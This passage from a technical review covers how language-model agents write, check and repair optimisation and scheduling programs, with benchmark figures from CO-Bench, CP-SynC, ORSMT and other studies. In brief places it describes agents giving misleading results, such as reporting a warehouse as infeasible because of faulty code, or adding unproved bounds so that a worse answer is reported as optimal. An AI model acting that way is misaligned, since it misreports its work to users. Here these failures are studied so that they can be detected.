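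The full system was cheap to run because it used GPT-4o-mini, a low-priced model. On the route problem, it used almost six times as many input tokens as o3-mini but cost about half a cent per problem, compared with 2.4 cents for o3-mini. Both models are old, and a current model might need less help preparing the input.

The knowledge base wrongly recommends the Held–Karp algorithm for travelling-salesman problems with up to 50 cities. This algorithm finds the shortest tour by working out the best route through every subset of cities, which takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. That is about 20 billion steps for 25 cities, but 2.8 × 10¹⁸ for 50, which would take nearly 90 years at a billion steps a second. The selection agent is instructed to choose by the stated graph size, so it would probably follow the recommendation, and tests on at most 25 nodes could not reveal the problem. Developers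 should run each algorithm at the largest size for which they recommend it.

### Heuristics written by agents

In *CO-Bench*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can write good search programs for 36 problems, including packing, scheduling and routing. Each program had 10 seconds per instance on one processor core. A solution scored 1 if it matched the best known solution and 0 if it was infeasible or late. For comparison, the researchers spent about half an hour per problem choosing and tuning a conventional solver.

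FunSearch performed best. It has a model repeatedly write or revise programs, and software keeps those that score well on practice instances. With o3-mini, it averaged 0.842 after 64 rounds, compared with 0.797 for the conventional solvers. When the same model was asked directly for a program, just once, it scored 0.571. Chain-of-Experts, which uses several specialist agents, scored only 0.295, so feedback from measured results seems to have mattered more than the number of roles.

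The agents' programs were less reliable than one might infer from this average. The best methods produced valid solutions to every test instance for 55.5 percent of the problems, while the conventional solvers did so for 61.1 percent. Most invalid results came from broken constraints or timeouts rather than code that would not run. The 10-second limit puts exact solvers at a disadvantage because they may need longer to find a first solution.

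The agents rarely chose the strongest existing tool. After 64 rounds of refinement by one of the methods, only a quarter of the programs used an existing solver. Throughout the search, the only solvers they used were OR-Tools, PuLP and SciPy, which are all general-purpose libraries. None used LKH, a specialised program for the travelling-salesman problem.

In *FrontierCO*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) made the comparison harder by allowing an hour per instance and using the strongest available solver for each of eight problems. Their instances included tours of up to 10 million cities. Methods based on machine learning, including three that use language models to write programs, remained well behind the human-designed solvers, especially on the harder instances. The language-model methods sometimes beat the best solver, but their results varied widely.

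Results from newer models contradict part of that account. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models a coding environment and open-source tools, but no commercial solver. In the autonomous runs, an agent had five hours to improve the schedule for one instance. In other runs, people supplied goals, feedback and research papers, but no solver code.

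On a job-shop instance with 100,000 operations, one of the agent-written programs found a schedule of length 525,515, compared with a previous best of 533,080. The same program, run unchanged on the other nine instances of that family, improved the best known schedule for all of them. Given equal time on the same workstation, it produced schedules 0.0 to 1.8 percent above the lower bound, compared with 2.6 to 5.8 percent for CP Optimizer and 2.4 to 4.4 percent for Hexaly.

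These results also show that a schedule found by a heuristic can sometimes be proved optimal. No schedule can be shorter than the total processing time of its longest job, so any schedule that matches this bound is optimal. Albrecht and colleagues count two of the ten instances as solved to optimality.

The agents wrote their own search for the whole instance and used CP-SAT for subproblems and bounds. CP Optimizer still did better than the agent-written program on a set of instances with transport robots where processing took much longer than travel. For a large problem that recurs, it makes sense to try both a solver and an agent-written heuristic, since the work of writing a reusable heuristic is spread over many runs. A special heuristic is unlikely to help much with a problem that a solver finishes in a minute.

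Several agents can share the writing of heuristics. In *HMACE* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a proposer describes strategies, a generator turns them into code, an evaluator runs the code on training instances, and a reflector keeps an archive of good heuristics that behave differently from one another. Only the proposer and the generator need a language model during each round, because ordinary code can evaluate the heuristics and maintain the archive. In a comparison with other language-model methods, the resulting heuristics had the smallest average gaps, 0.464 percent on the travelling-salesman problem and 0.223 percent on bin packing with items that arrive one at a time. The search used 0.13 million tokens for the first problem and 0.42 million for the second.

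### An experiment on scheduling programs

If the agent chooses a solver, it still has to write the program that calls it. In October 2026, Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues compared three ways of producing such programs for CP Optimizer, IBM's constraint-programming solver:

- **Direct call:** the language model writes the formulation and the program in one response, with no tools.
- **Single agent:** one agent does both jobs and can look up the solver's documentation.
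- **Formulator and coder:** one agent writes the formulation, the queries that load the data and a plan for the program. A second agent, with access to the documentation, writes the program.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were tested on six problems, with three repetitions of each combination, for a total of 162 attempts. The prompts described each problem in plain language and listed the columns of a database with a few sample rows. The program had to load the actual values itself.

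The researchers ran each program once, for at most 60 seconds, and never returned an error message to the model. They counted a program as correct as written if it finished without errors and reported the same objective value as their own reference program. To judge the formulations separately, they repaired only the code of each failed program, left its variables, constraints and objective alone, and ran it again. The sizes in the table refer to the reference formulations:

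| Problem | Variables | Constraints | Programs correct as written (of 27) | Formulations correct (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottling line with cleaning between flavours | 56 | 60 | 11 | 26 |
| Machining workshop with due dates | 54 | 60 | 15 | 27 |
| Injection moulding with three shared operators | 56 | 39 | 12 | 26 |
| Warehouse with one vehicle and one picking station | 168 | 141 | 15 | 26 |
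| Warehouse with limited stock on each pallet | 2,063 | 2,281 | 5 | 12 |
| Warehouse with two vehicles, two robots and a buffer | 3,382 | 3,920 | 0 | 4 |

The three classical scheduling problems each had a complication that textbooks usually omit, such as capping that must start the moment filling ends. The models handled these complications well, and nearly all their formulations of the first four problems were correct. About half of those correct formulations failed because of the code. On the two largest problems, formulating the problem was also a serious obstacle.

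The results by workflow were:

| | Direct call | Single agent | Formulator and coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs correct as written (%) | 14.8 | 33.3 | 59.3 |
| Correct formulations (%) | 68.5 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Mean time (seconds) | 142 | 258 | 370 |
| Mean tokens | about 12,000 | 0.44 million | 0.73 million |

A separate formulator did not produce better formulations. Both agent workflows got 42 of 54 formulations right. The direct call got 37, but five of its other responses contained no complete program to assess. Without those five, its rate would be 76 percent, close to the agent workflows' 78 percent. The second agent improved only the code, perhaps because the coder received a settled formulation and ready-made data queries and could concentrate on the solver's functions.

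Using two agents improved results with all three models, but results still varied between repetitions. Of the combinations of model, workflow and problem that produced at least one correct program, 85 percent did so in only one or two of the three attempts, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will work.

The choice of model affected token use much more than the choice of problem. With two agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 0.18 million tokens per attempt and got 66.7 percent of its programs right, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used 1.31 million and got 50 percent right. Input made up 96 percent of the tokens in both agent workflows because every tool call sent the whole conversation to the model again. The formulator used under 2 percent of the tokens in its workflow but took 30 percent of the time. Using two agents took the longest per attempt, but not per correct program.

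### Searching the documentation, then confirming

A language model may remember that a solver has a function for tasks that must not overlap but get the function's name, location or input order wrong. The documentation server used in this experiment addresses this common problem. The full documentation has 333 entries and takes up about 77,000 tokens, but a typical formulation uses about 20 of them, so the server lets the agent retrieve entries as it needs them.

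It separates searching from confirming. A search returns possible names with short summaries, and the agent may not write code from these alone. A confirmation request returns the complete entry for an exact name, or reports that the name is missing. It never substitutes a similar name, which would hide the agent's mistake. The agent has to follow four steps before it writes the program:

1. Search for all the concepts in the formulation with one request.
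2. Confirm every function it intends to use with one request.
3. Find and read one or two solved examples with a similar structure.
4. Check that no name remains unresolved.

Grouping the requests lowers costs because each extra call resends the conversation. The server ends every response with the next required step, in case the model has stopped following its instructions.

In one run, the coder searched for nine concepts and tried to confirm 15 names, but three were missing. Two were in a different module (a named part of the library), and the coder corrected these with further requests. The third was the module for reading the solver's results, which the server's documentation did not include. The coder then read two examples, one for the order of production stages and one for changeover times, and wrote the program after six calls.

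That missing module was a serious omission, because Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues found that invented functions for reading results were the most common single error in the experiment. A lookup tool can confirm only what its documentation covers, so developers should check that it covers the whole program, including the report at the end.

### What was wrong with the code

Of the 162 attempts, 104 failed as written. The researchers found 159 distinct coding errors in 94 of them:

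| Kind of error | Number | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 43 | 30 functions for reading the solver's results |
| Misuse of real functions or objects | 78 | 29 imports from the wrong module; 13 time limits set on an object that did not yet exist |
| Format or environment faults | 29 | 7 cases of prose mixed with code; 7 wrong database paths; 6 truncated programs |
| Silent errors | 9 | 7 mistakes with optional intervals |

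Only about a quarter of these errors were hallucinations in the narrow sense of names that do not exist. Misuse was almost twice as common, and confirming that a name exists does not prevent it. For instance, six errors came from applying Python's *max()* or *if* to solver variables. Python evaluates such code before the solver has given the variables values.

In the agent workflows, the most common first failure was an import, in 8 programs by the two-agent team and 14 by the single agent. Programs from the direct call had only three such failures, and more often failed while building the model (15) or reporting results (13). The documentation may even have contributed to the agents' import failures, if its arrangement by module led them to import functions from the wrong place.

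Nine of the direct call's programs printed the right objective value before they crashed. If programs like these counted as correct, the success rate would rise from 15 to 31 percent for the direct call, from 33 to 39 percent for the single agent and from 59 to 63 percent for the two-agent team. The direct call would then be much closer to the single agent, but a user would still be missing part of the report, possibly the schedule.

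The mistake with optional intervals is worth following step by step. In CP Optimizer, an interval represents a task with a start and an end, and an optional interval represents a task that may not take place. Suppose either of two vehicles can bring a pallet to a robot, and picking must start when the pallet arrives. The program has one optional interval for each vehicle's trip, with ends e₁ and e₂, and a start time s for picking. A model might write:

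- e₁ = s
- e₂ = s

If the first vehicle makes the trip and arrives at minute 40, the first line requires s to be 40. The second trip does not take place, so the solver evaluates its end as 0, and the second line requires s to be 0. No value of s satisfies both lines. The correct program applies each equation only if that trip takes place. The faulty program runs without an error message but finds the problem infeasible, so an agent could easily report that the warehouse has no possible schedule.

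Most failures were much easier to notice, and Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues classify 89 of the 104 as loud. Of the other 15 programs, 14 found no schedule in 60 seconds or declared the problem infeasible, and one reported an objective value better than a proven bound. None returned a feasible schedule worse than the reference. Solver code therefore looks fairly safe, because a user at least learns that something is wrong.

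Small corrections to the code fixed 63 of the 104 failures and raised the number of correct programs from 58 to 121. Seven other programs began returning feasible schedules after the corrections, but these were worse than the reference. Six were 2 to 8 percent worse, and one was twice as long. The coding errors had hidden faults in the formulation, so a program that starts to run after a repair still needs checking.

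Comparing objective values may have counted some correct formulations of the largest warehouse problem as wrong. The reference schedule was only the best known, with a remaining gap of 84 percent, and a correct but slower formulation might not have matched it within a minute.

### Would a single agent catch up if it could run its code?

No workflow in this experiment could run its program, read the error message and fix the code. The results therefore show what each workflow can produce on its first attempt, but this restriction may put the single agent at a disadvantage. Of the 63 programs that small corrections fixed, 29 came from the direct call, 24 from the single agent and 10 from the two-agent team. After the corrections, the single agent and the team each had 42 correct programs.

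An agent that could run its code would see many of these faults immediately. Importing from the wrong module, the most common kind of misuse, stops the program on its first run with an error that names the missing function. A repair loop could therefore remove much of the team's advantage, but probably not all of it, because the researchers had a working reference program to consult when they made their corrections. An agent would have only the error message, and the optional-interval mistake doesn't produce one.

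The experiment also changes several things at once. The direct call had neither documentation nor further turns, so its lower score could be due to either or both. The team had a formulator with a detailed output format, and a single agent might do as well if it had to write the same data queries and plan before any code. The results support separating formulation from coding when a program has only one chance to run, but they do not show that two agents beat one agent with an ordinary coding environment, which is how most people would use a current model.

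### Making a correct program faster

A correct program can still be too slow. The simplest remedy is to ask for speed in the prompt, which Wang, Song and colleagues tried on all three kinds of program. The median speed-up was only 3 to 12 percent, and many instances took longer to solve. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and CP-SAT's Python interface, the share of instances solved correctly fell from 44 to 37 percent, while it hardly changed for the two stronger models.

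They call the underlying problem a heuristic trap. In search programs, a model may replace a complete search with one that examines only nearby solutions. In solver programs, it may add an unproved bound. Suppose it adds a constraint to the four-item formulation that limits the total value to 45. The solver then returns A1 with A2, worth 42, and reports it as optimal, because the constraint excludes the true optimum of 46.

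Voboril and Szeider (2026), in *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, started from programs that were already correct, which gave them something to test each change against. Their agent receives a program and three small training instances. It writes new versions until five pass a validation procedure, then chooses the one it considers best. For each training instance, the procedure has three steps:

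1. Run the new program for up to 20 seconds.
2. Fix the variables in the original program to the values of the new solution, and run the original. If it is infeasible, the new solution breaks an original requirement or reports the wrong objective value, and the procedure rejects the new program.
3. Run the original program on its own and compare the objective values.

If a new version of the four-item program lost its capacity rule and returned A1, A2 and B1, the second step would reject that load. A version with the unproved limit of 45 would pass, because A1 with A2 is a feasible load. Only the third step could show that this version had done worse, and only if the original program found the better load in time. The procedure therefore protects against invalid solutions more reliably than against the loss of better ones.

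In one run, it caught a mistake in an argument that looked sound. The problem was to select a fixed number of items that are as different from one another as possible. For each pair of items i and j, the agent introduced a variable y that should equal 1 when the selection includes both:

- y ≤ xᵢ
- y ≤ xⱼ
- y ≥ xᵢ + xⱼ − 1

The agent then deleted the third line, reasoning that the solver would set y to 1 anyway because each pair adds to the objective. This holds for an optimal solution, but a solver that stops at a time limit may return a selection with some y still at 0. The reported value is then too low for the items selected. When the procedure put the selection and its reported value into the original program, the two contradicted each other. The agent later added a rule fixing the total number of selected pairs, which made the shorter version valid, but it chose another version that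 performed better.

Voboril and Szeider ran the agent with GPT-5.6 Sol ten times on each of 15 problems and tested every chosen program on ten new instances with a 60-second limit. The new program found a better solution than the original in 1,028 of 1,500 comparisons (68.5 percent). It found an equally good one in 181 and a worse one in 281, and ten comparisons produced no value. The average improvement was 14.7 percent, and none of the solutions violated the original program's requirements.

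The gains depended on the original program. Matching students with mentors improved by 56 percent on average, while a knapsack problem with several capacity limits did not improve. Its standard formulation was already compact, with one variable per item and one constraint per limit. Voboril and Szeider had also left constraints that exclude equivalent solutions (for example, the same load with two identical trucks swapped) out of the original programs, so programs by experienced modellers would probably have less room for improvement.

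A run with GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of seven minutes and 402,000 tokens. In a smaller comparison on four problems, with 40 test instances in total, more expensive models did somewhat better:

| Model | Cost per problem | Minutes per problem | Test instances improved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $4.08 | 6.6 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.25 | 14.9 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.22 | 6.6 | 33 |
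| DeepSeek 4 Flash | $0.06 | 24.7 | 31 |

The agent's ability to diagnose and revise its programs contributed little. Voboril and Szeider also asked GPT-5.6 Sol for five separate programs, without giving it feedback, and used the same procedure to select the best valid one. This improved 101 of 150 test instances, compared with an average of 102.8 for the agent. A single unchecked program improved 64. Most of the gain therefore came from generating several programs and measuring them, which can be done without an agent.

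Results on the three training instances were also a useful guide to whether a new program was worth keeping. Programs that improved results on all three also improved results on an average of 8.6 of the ten test instances, compared with 0.3 for programs that improved none. A user can therefore discard a new program that does poorly on the training instances before using it, and keep the original.

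## Checking a returned solution and repairing the program

Voboril and Szeider could compare each new program with one they already trusted. An agent working from a client's description usually has no trusted program, so it has to check the solver's answer against the description and the data.

### Five checks, in order

1. **The program compiles and runs.** A misspelt function name fails here, and the error message usually shows where.
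2. **The solver returns a usable status.** "Optimal" and "feasible" are usable, while "unknown" calls for more time or a faster program. "Infeasible" may be the true answer, or it may come from a constraint that the agent reversed or invented.
3. **The output has the right form.** For the four-item problem, this means a list of item names that all exist, with no name appearing twice.
4. **The solution meets every requirement.** The checker recomputes each one from the client's data.
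5. **The objective value is right.** The checker recalculates it from the solution and compares it with the reported value.

The third check proves little by itself. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, plain Python search programs often passed it with solutions that the verifier then rejected.

The fourth check has to use the client's data, not the program's copy of it. Suppose an agent copied A1's weight as 2 instead of 6. The solver would return A1, A2 and B1, which weigh 10 by the program's figures. A checker that took its weights from the program would pass this load, but one that read the client's item list would find a weight of 14.

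A checker for the four-item problem needs only a few lines of Python:

```python
# weight and value of each item, from the client's list
ITEMS = {"A1": (6, 30), "A2": (4, 12), "B1": (4, 16), "B2": (5, 15)}
CAPACITY = 10

def check(load, reported_value):
    if len(set(load)) < len(load) or not set(load) <= set(ITEMS):
        return ["FORM: unknown or repeated item"]
    faults = []
    weight = sum(ITEMS[i][0] for i in load)
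    value = sum(ITEMS[i][1] for i in load)
    if weight > CAPACITY:
        faults.append(f"CAPACITY: weight is {weight}")
    if "A1" in load and "B2" in load:
        faults.append("SEPARATE: A1 and B2 are together")
    if value != reported_value:
        faults.append(f"VALUE: load is worth {value}")
    return faults
```

| Load | Reported value | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| A1, B1 | 46 | none |
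| A1, A2, B1 | 58 | CAPACITY: weight is 14 |
| A1, B2 | 45 | CAPACITY: weight is 11; SEPARATE: A1 and B2 are together |
| A1, B1 | 40 | VALUE: load is worth 46 |
| A1, A2 | 42 | none |

The labels match those in the hand-off, so a repair agent can find the relevant constraint directly. The comparisons also need a small tolerance when the data contain decimals, because solvers round.

When a checker rejects a solution, the error may be in either the checker or the program that produced the solution. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large optimisation problems, ran its checkers on every solution that Gurobi had produced. Some of the reported violations arose because a checker's tolerances were too tight, its constraints were coded wrongly, or it read the solver's output in a different way. Others came from real faults in the solver code, such as omitted constraints.

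### Why optimality is harder to check

The last load in the table passes every check, although A1 with B1 is worth 4 more. A feasibility check examines only one solution, so even with thousands of items it takes just some additions and comparisons. Whether a solution is optimal also depends on all the others. A single better load refutes a claim of optimality, but confirming the claim requires showing that no better load exists.

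For a small instance, the checker can list every combination. For a larger one, it can use a separate bound, such as the price calculation that showed no load could be worth more than 46. Otherwise it has to rely on a solver's proof.

A checker can also use a solver to look for a strictly better solution, as in the earlier SAT example, where a value of at least 47 was impossible. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, describe a system that uses an SMT solver to check, in order, whether the reported solution is feasible, whether it has the reported value, and whether any feasible solution beats that value by more than the rounding tolerance. As with any solver's proof, the results apply only to the formulation given to the solver.

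### CP-SynC: three programs, three checkers and a vote

Song and Cohen (2026), in *CP-SynC*, combine these checks with several attempts at each problem. Their system writes MiniZinc and works as follows:

1. **Write three programs.** With larger language models, each modelling agent starts from a different text: the original description, a version that the model has tidied and corrected, or a version with a modelling plan added. With smaller models, all three agents start from the original, and random sampling provides the variety.
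2. **Write three checkers.** Each validation agent turns the description into a Python checker without seeing any of the programs.
3. **Run and repair.** Each program has to compile, produce a solution and give its output in the right form. If it fails, its modelling agent gets the error message and tries to fix it, up to four times. A repaired program starts again at the first check, because a fix may break something that worked before.
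4. **Apply the checkers.** If at least two of the three reject the solution, the modelling agent reads their feedback and their code. It can repair the program, or reject the feedback and keep the program as it is.
5. **Vote.** Three selection agents see all the surviving programs, the checkers and the results. Each agent criticises the candidates, then votes for one of them or for none.
6. **Start again if necessary.** If nothing survives or wins, the system rewrites the description and makes one more attempt. If that fails too, it returns a random program that passed the checks in step 3.

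The second check has a weakness in this design, because the system treats "infeasible" as a failure and tells the modelling agent to assume that the input data are valid. That works for a benchmark in which every problem has a solution, but a client whose requirements conflict could never get the correct answer, which is that no solution exists.

Song and Cohen tested the system on 100 problems from research, industry and puzzle collections. A solution counted as correct if it met every constraint of a reference formulation and, where there was an objective, was optimal. They compared it with two earlier systems. Two-Step writes one program and repairs it up to three times. CP-Bench uses expert-written modelling advice, ten programs and up to ten rounds of self-verification. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs:

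| Language model | Two-Step | CP-Bench | CP-SynC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.7 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-Next | 59.7 | 68.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o | 54.3 | 65.3 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.0 | 56.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19.0 | 48.3 | 67.0 |

The strongest model gained only two points over CP-Bench, while DeepSeek-V3 gained 21. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models probably have less to gain. Syntax errors were the most common failure, so much of the difficulty was specific to MiniZinc.

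### What brought the gain

Song and Cohen then removed parts of the system, using the two smaller models. For each version, the table gives the percentage of problems solved and, in brackets, the percentage for which at least one candidate program was correct:

| Version | Qwen3-Next | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no repair | 47.7 | 22.0 |
| One program, up to four repairs | 69.0 | 41.3 |
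| Three programs with repair, majority vote on the solution | 78.0 (86.3) | 64.3 (70.0) |
| The same, with checkers guiding repair and choice | 77.7 (83.7) | 63.7 (66.0) |
| The same, with selection agents but no checkers | 78.7 (84.3) | 65.0 (67.0) |
| Full system | 82.3 (83.0) | 67.0 (68.3) |

Writing three programs and repairing them from ordinary error messages, without a checker or critic, accounts for 30 of the 35 points gained with Qwen3-Next and 42 of the 45 gained with Gemini. Adding the checkers alone lowered the scores slightly, which Song and Cohen attribute to agents revising programs to satisfy faulty checkers. The checkers helped only when the selection agents could read them and discount the bad ones. This solved about four more problems in a hundred with Qwen3-Next and three more with Gemini.

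The full system almost always chooses a correct program if it has one. With Qwen3-Next, the share of problems it solved was only 0.7 percentage points below the share with a correct candidate, compared with a gap of 8.3 points for the simple vote. But the gap shrank partly because fewer problems had a correct candidate, 83.0 percent instead of 86.3. The feedback may have broken some correct programs before the vote, although differences this small could also be chance.

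### Voting among candidates

A majority vote needs no checker. If three programs for the four-item problem report values of 46, 46 and 42, the system returns a load worth 46. The vote should usually be on the objective value, because two correct programs can return different solutions that are equally good. The vote can give a wrong answer when several programs share a mistake. At a capacity of 15, if two of three programs omit the rule about A1 and B2, the vote selects their value of 61 over the correct value of 58.

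Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, measured how voting combines with checking. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote eight programs for each of 644 easy linear problems. Its most likely program was right for 37.7 percent of the problems, and a majority vote raised this to 43.6 percent. At least one of the eight was right for 56.7 percent.

The researchers then removed suspicious candidates before the vote, using a test that changes a number in the program and flags the program if the objective value barely changes. Accuracy fell to 29.8 percent. Filtering corrected 10 of the plain vote's errors but lost 99 of its correct answers. The same test had flagged 54.9 percent of a separate set of correct formulations, so it was removing many correct votes.

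A strict judge can still be useful for choosing among several candidates. On a different set of problems, a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged each candidate before the vote and raised accuracy from 39.3 to 43.9 percent. Across all the test sets, it flagged 36 percent of the candidates with the right value as incorrect, but it also caught 96.5 percent of the wrong ones.

### How often checks reject correct work

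Song and Cohen measured false rejections directly. Each model wrote three checkers for every problem, which they ran on a solution known to be correct. Each model also wrote three critiques of the correct reference formulation. The table shows how often each kind of check found a fault that wasn't there:

| Language model | Generated checkers (%) | Critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7 | 46.3 |
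| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.7 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 25.3 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26.0 | 72.0 |

Checkers probably do better than critics because testing one solution by calculation is easier than following an unfamiliar formulation and judging whether each part is necessary. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the best checkers, but as a critic it still rejected nearly half of the correct formulations.

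These rates explain why CP-SynC waits for two checkers to agree. If each of three independent checkers wrongly rejected 25 percent of correct solutions, at least one would reject 58 percent of them, but two or more would reject only 16 percent. The test did not measure how many wrong solutions the checkers catch, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored perfectly.

A common cause is a requirement that the checker's author invented. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examines 100 invalid tests that language models wrote for ordinary code. The largest group, 28 percent, checked for behaviour that the specification did not require. The equivalent for the four-item problem would be a checker that requires the bag to be full. It would accept A1 with B1 at a capacity of 10 but reject the same load at a capacity of 11, even though that load is still optimal.

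In ORSMT's evaluation, the structural critique in Opt-Verifier flagged 58 percent of the 7,867 outputs whose written formulation and program were equivalent. Zhang and colleagues call this a false-positive rate, but a formulation and a program can be equivalent and both be wrong. Some of the flags were surely deserved, since 3,279 of these outputs had no correct answer. Even if the critique flagged all 3,279, it also flagged at least 28 percent of the rest, which were consistent and had the right answer.

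Newer judges do better on some tests. Li and Hai gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a mixture of correct formulations and formulations with one deliberate error. A vote over five of its judgements caught 93 percent of the errors and wrongly rejected 12 percent of the correct formulations. In most of the wrong rejections, the model claimed that variables should have been whole numbers, which the reference formulations didn't require. These were simple problems with artificial errors, so the 36 percent rate on real candidates is a better guide to practice.

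### When repair does more harm than good

A false rejection does damage only if the agent acts on it and breaks a correct program. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for this trade-off. Let p be the share of programs that are correct before the check, d the share of wrong programs that the check detects, and f the share of correct programs that it rejects. Let r be the chance that a repair fixes a wrong program, and b the chance that it breaks a correct one. After one round, the share of correct programs is

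p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)dr

so repair helps only if (1 − p)dr is greater than pfb. Take a check with d = 0.7 and f = 0.25, and an agent whose repairs fix half of the wrong programs and break half of the correct ones. If 60 percent of the programs are correct at first, the round raises this to 66.5 percent. If 90 percent are correct at first, it lowers the share to 82 percent. A stronger model gives a fallible check more correct work to spoil.

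The ORSMT comparison fits this pattern. Zhang and colleagues applied several repair methods to 18,204 outputs from Qwen2.5 models, of which 27 percent were correct. Opt-Verifier's full procedure corrected 2,650 outputs and spoiled 511. This was clearly a net gain for such weak models, but at the same rates the procedure would spoil more outputs than it corrected if more than about 66 percent were correct to begin with. ORSMT itself spoiled none, because it adopts a new version only if it passes all the required checks and otherwise keeps the original.

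CP-SynC lets the agent reject feedback, which lowers b, the chance of breaking a correct program. The agent might also reject valid feedback and keep a wrong program. Song and Cohen don't report how often either happens.

### Repair the program or start again

Error messages are useful at first, but an agent can keep making the same mistake. Song and Cohen compared two ways of using 64 model calls per problem. In one, the agent kept repairing the same program. In the other, it abandoned a program after four failed repairs and wrote a new one, up to 12 times.

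With repair alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite levelled off at about 52 percent after eight repairs. It passed that score after two fresh restarts and reached about 66 percent after eight. Qwen3-Next levelled off at about 76 percent after four repairs. It matched that score after four restarts and then improved only a little. Restarting therefore helped the weaker model much more, perhaps because its first attempts more often took a wrong approach.

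*The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) reports a similar effect on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. It models the usefulness of the t-th repair as E₀e^(−λt), where E₀ is the success rate of the first attempt and λ is the rate of decline. Most of the 18 language models tested lost 60 to 80 percent of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. The tasks left after each round are also the harder ones, so the decline alone doesn't prove that the models were stuck.

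In a second experiment, nine models had six attempts per task, either all in one conversation or with the conversation cleared at a point based on each model's rate of decline. All nine did better when the conversation was cleared after an estimated 80 percent decline. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6 to 81.7 percent, while Qwen2.5-Coder gained less than half a percentage point. When it was cleared after a 50 percent decline, seven did better and two did slightly worse. These are mostly small, old models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every task within about two attempts, so the right number of repairs has to be measured for each model.

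### OptimAI: choosing which plan to debug

A fresh start throws away the earlier work. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *OptimAI*, keep several plans open instead. A planner proposes, for example, three combinations of solver and algorithm, and a coder writes a program for each. While none of the programs works, another agent, the decider, scores them, and the system debugs the one with the highest value of

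UCBᵢ = r̃ᵢ + c√(ln(Σⱼnⱼ) / nᵢ)

Here r̃ᵢ is the decider's score for plan i, and nᵢ is a count that starts at 1 and rises each time the system debugs that plan. The second term grows for plans that the system has neglected, and c controls how much weight that term gets. The rule comes from research on multi-armed bandits, the problem of dividing a limited number of tries among options with unknown rewards.

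Suppose the scores are 70, 64 and 50 and stay the same, and c is 10√2, the value in OptimAI:

| Round | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan to debug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **84.8** | 78.8 | 64.8 | 1 |
| 2 | **81.8** | 80.7 | 66.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 80.4 | **81.9** | 67.9 | 2 |

After two unsuccessful rounds on the decider's first choice, the system switches to the second plan. If the decider gave every plan the same score, the system would debug them all equally often. The system needs some way to switch because the decider's first choice was the successful plan only about 40 percent of the time.

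Thind and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4o on hard problems, which they defined as needing more than three rounds of debugging. Accuracy was 69 percent both with and without the rule, but average token use per problem fell from 64,552 to 18,072 with it. The total and average token counts imply only 13 problems, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

The equal accuracy makes sense, because the rule is used to find a program that runs, and a program can run without solving the problem. More than 99 percent of OptimAI's final programs ran without error, but OptimAI with GPT-4o solved only 79 percent of the problems in NLP4LP. In a separate experiment that removed one role at a time, debugging rounds rose from 1.7 to 7.8 without the planner and to 6.2 without the agent that criticises failed code.

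### How many accepted programs are correct

If an agent keeps writing new programs until one passes a check, how likely is that program to be correct? Take 100 programs, of which 60 are correct, and a check that wrongly rejects 25 percent of the correct ones and detects 70 percent of the wrong ones. The check accepts 45 correct programs and 12 wrong ones, so 45 of the 57 accepted programs, or 79 percent, are correct. In general, the share is

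p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

The denominator is the chance that a program passes. Its inverse is the average number of attempts needed to get one that passes, here 1/0.57, or about 1.75. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same fraction and calls it a ceiling, because further attempts cannot raise the success rate above it. If the agent must stop after N attempts, its chance of ending with a correct program is the ceiling multiplied by the chance that at least one of the N passes.

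The table applies this to four checks, with p = 0.6 throughout:

| Check | f (%) | d (%) | Accepted programs correct (%) | Average attempts | Correct program within three attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated checker | 25 | 70 | 79 | 1.75 | 73 |
| Probes, with a full reference formulation | 0 | 56 | 77 | 1.29 | 76 |
| The same probes without a reference | 0 | 29 | 68 | 1.13 | 68 |
| Separate, stronger model as judge | 36 | 96.5 | 97 | 2.50 | 76 |

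The first row uses a false-rejection rate typical of CP-SynC's checkers and an assumed detection rate. The other rows use Li and Hai's measurements. Their probes cannot reject a program that uses the client's numbers in the roles the description gives them, but they miss many errors, especially when no reference formulation is available.

A generated checker and the probes with a reference give nearly the same share of correct programs, 79 and 77 percent. The checker needs more attempts, so the probes do better if the agent can make only three. The programs that the strict judge accepts are by far the most trustworthy, but it often rejects all three attempts. The judge's figures come from a strong model judging a much weaker one on mostly textbook problems, so they may not apply to a model that judges its own work.

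A check makes accepted programs more likely to be correct only if it rejects a larger share of wrong programs than of correct ones. If the generated checker rejected 25 percent of wrong programs, the same share as it rejects of correct ones, 60 percent of accepted programs would be correct, the same as without the check.

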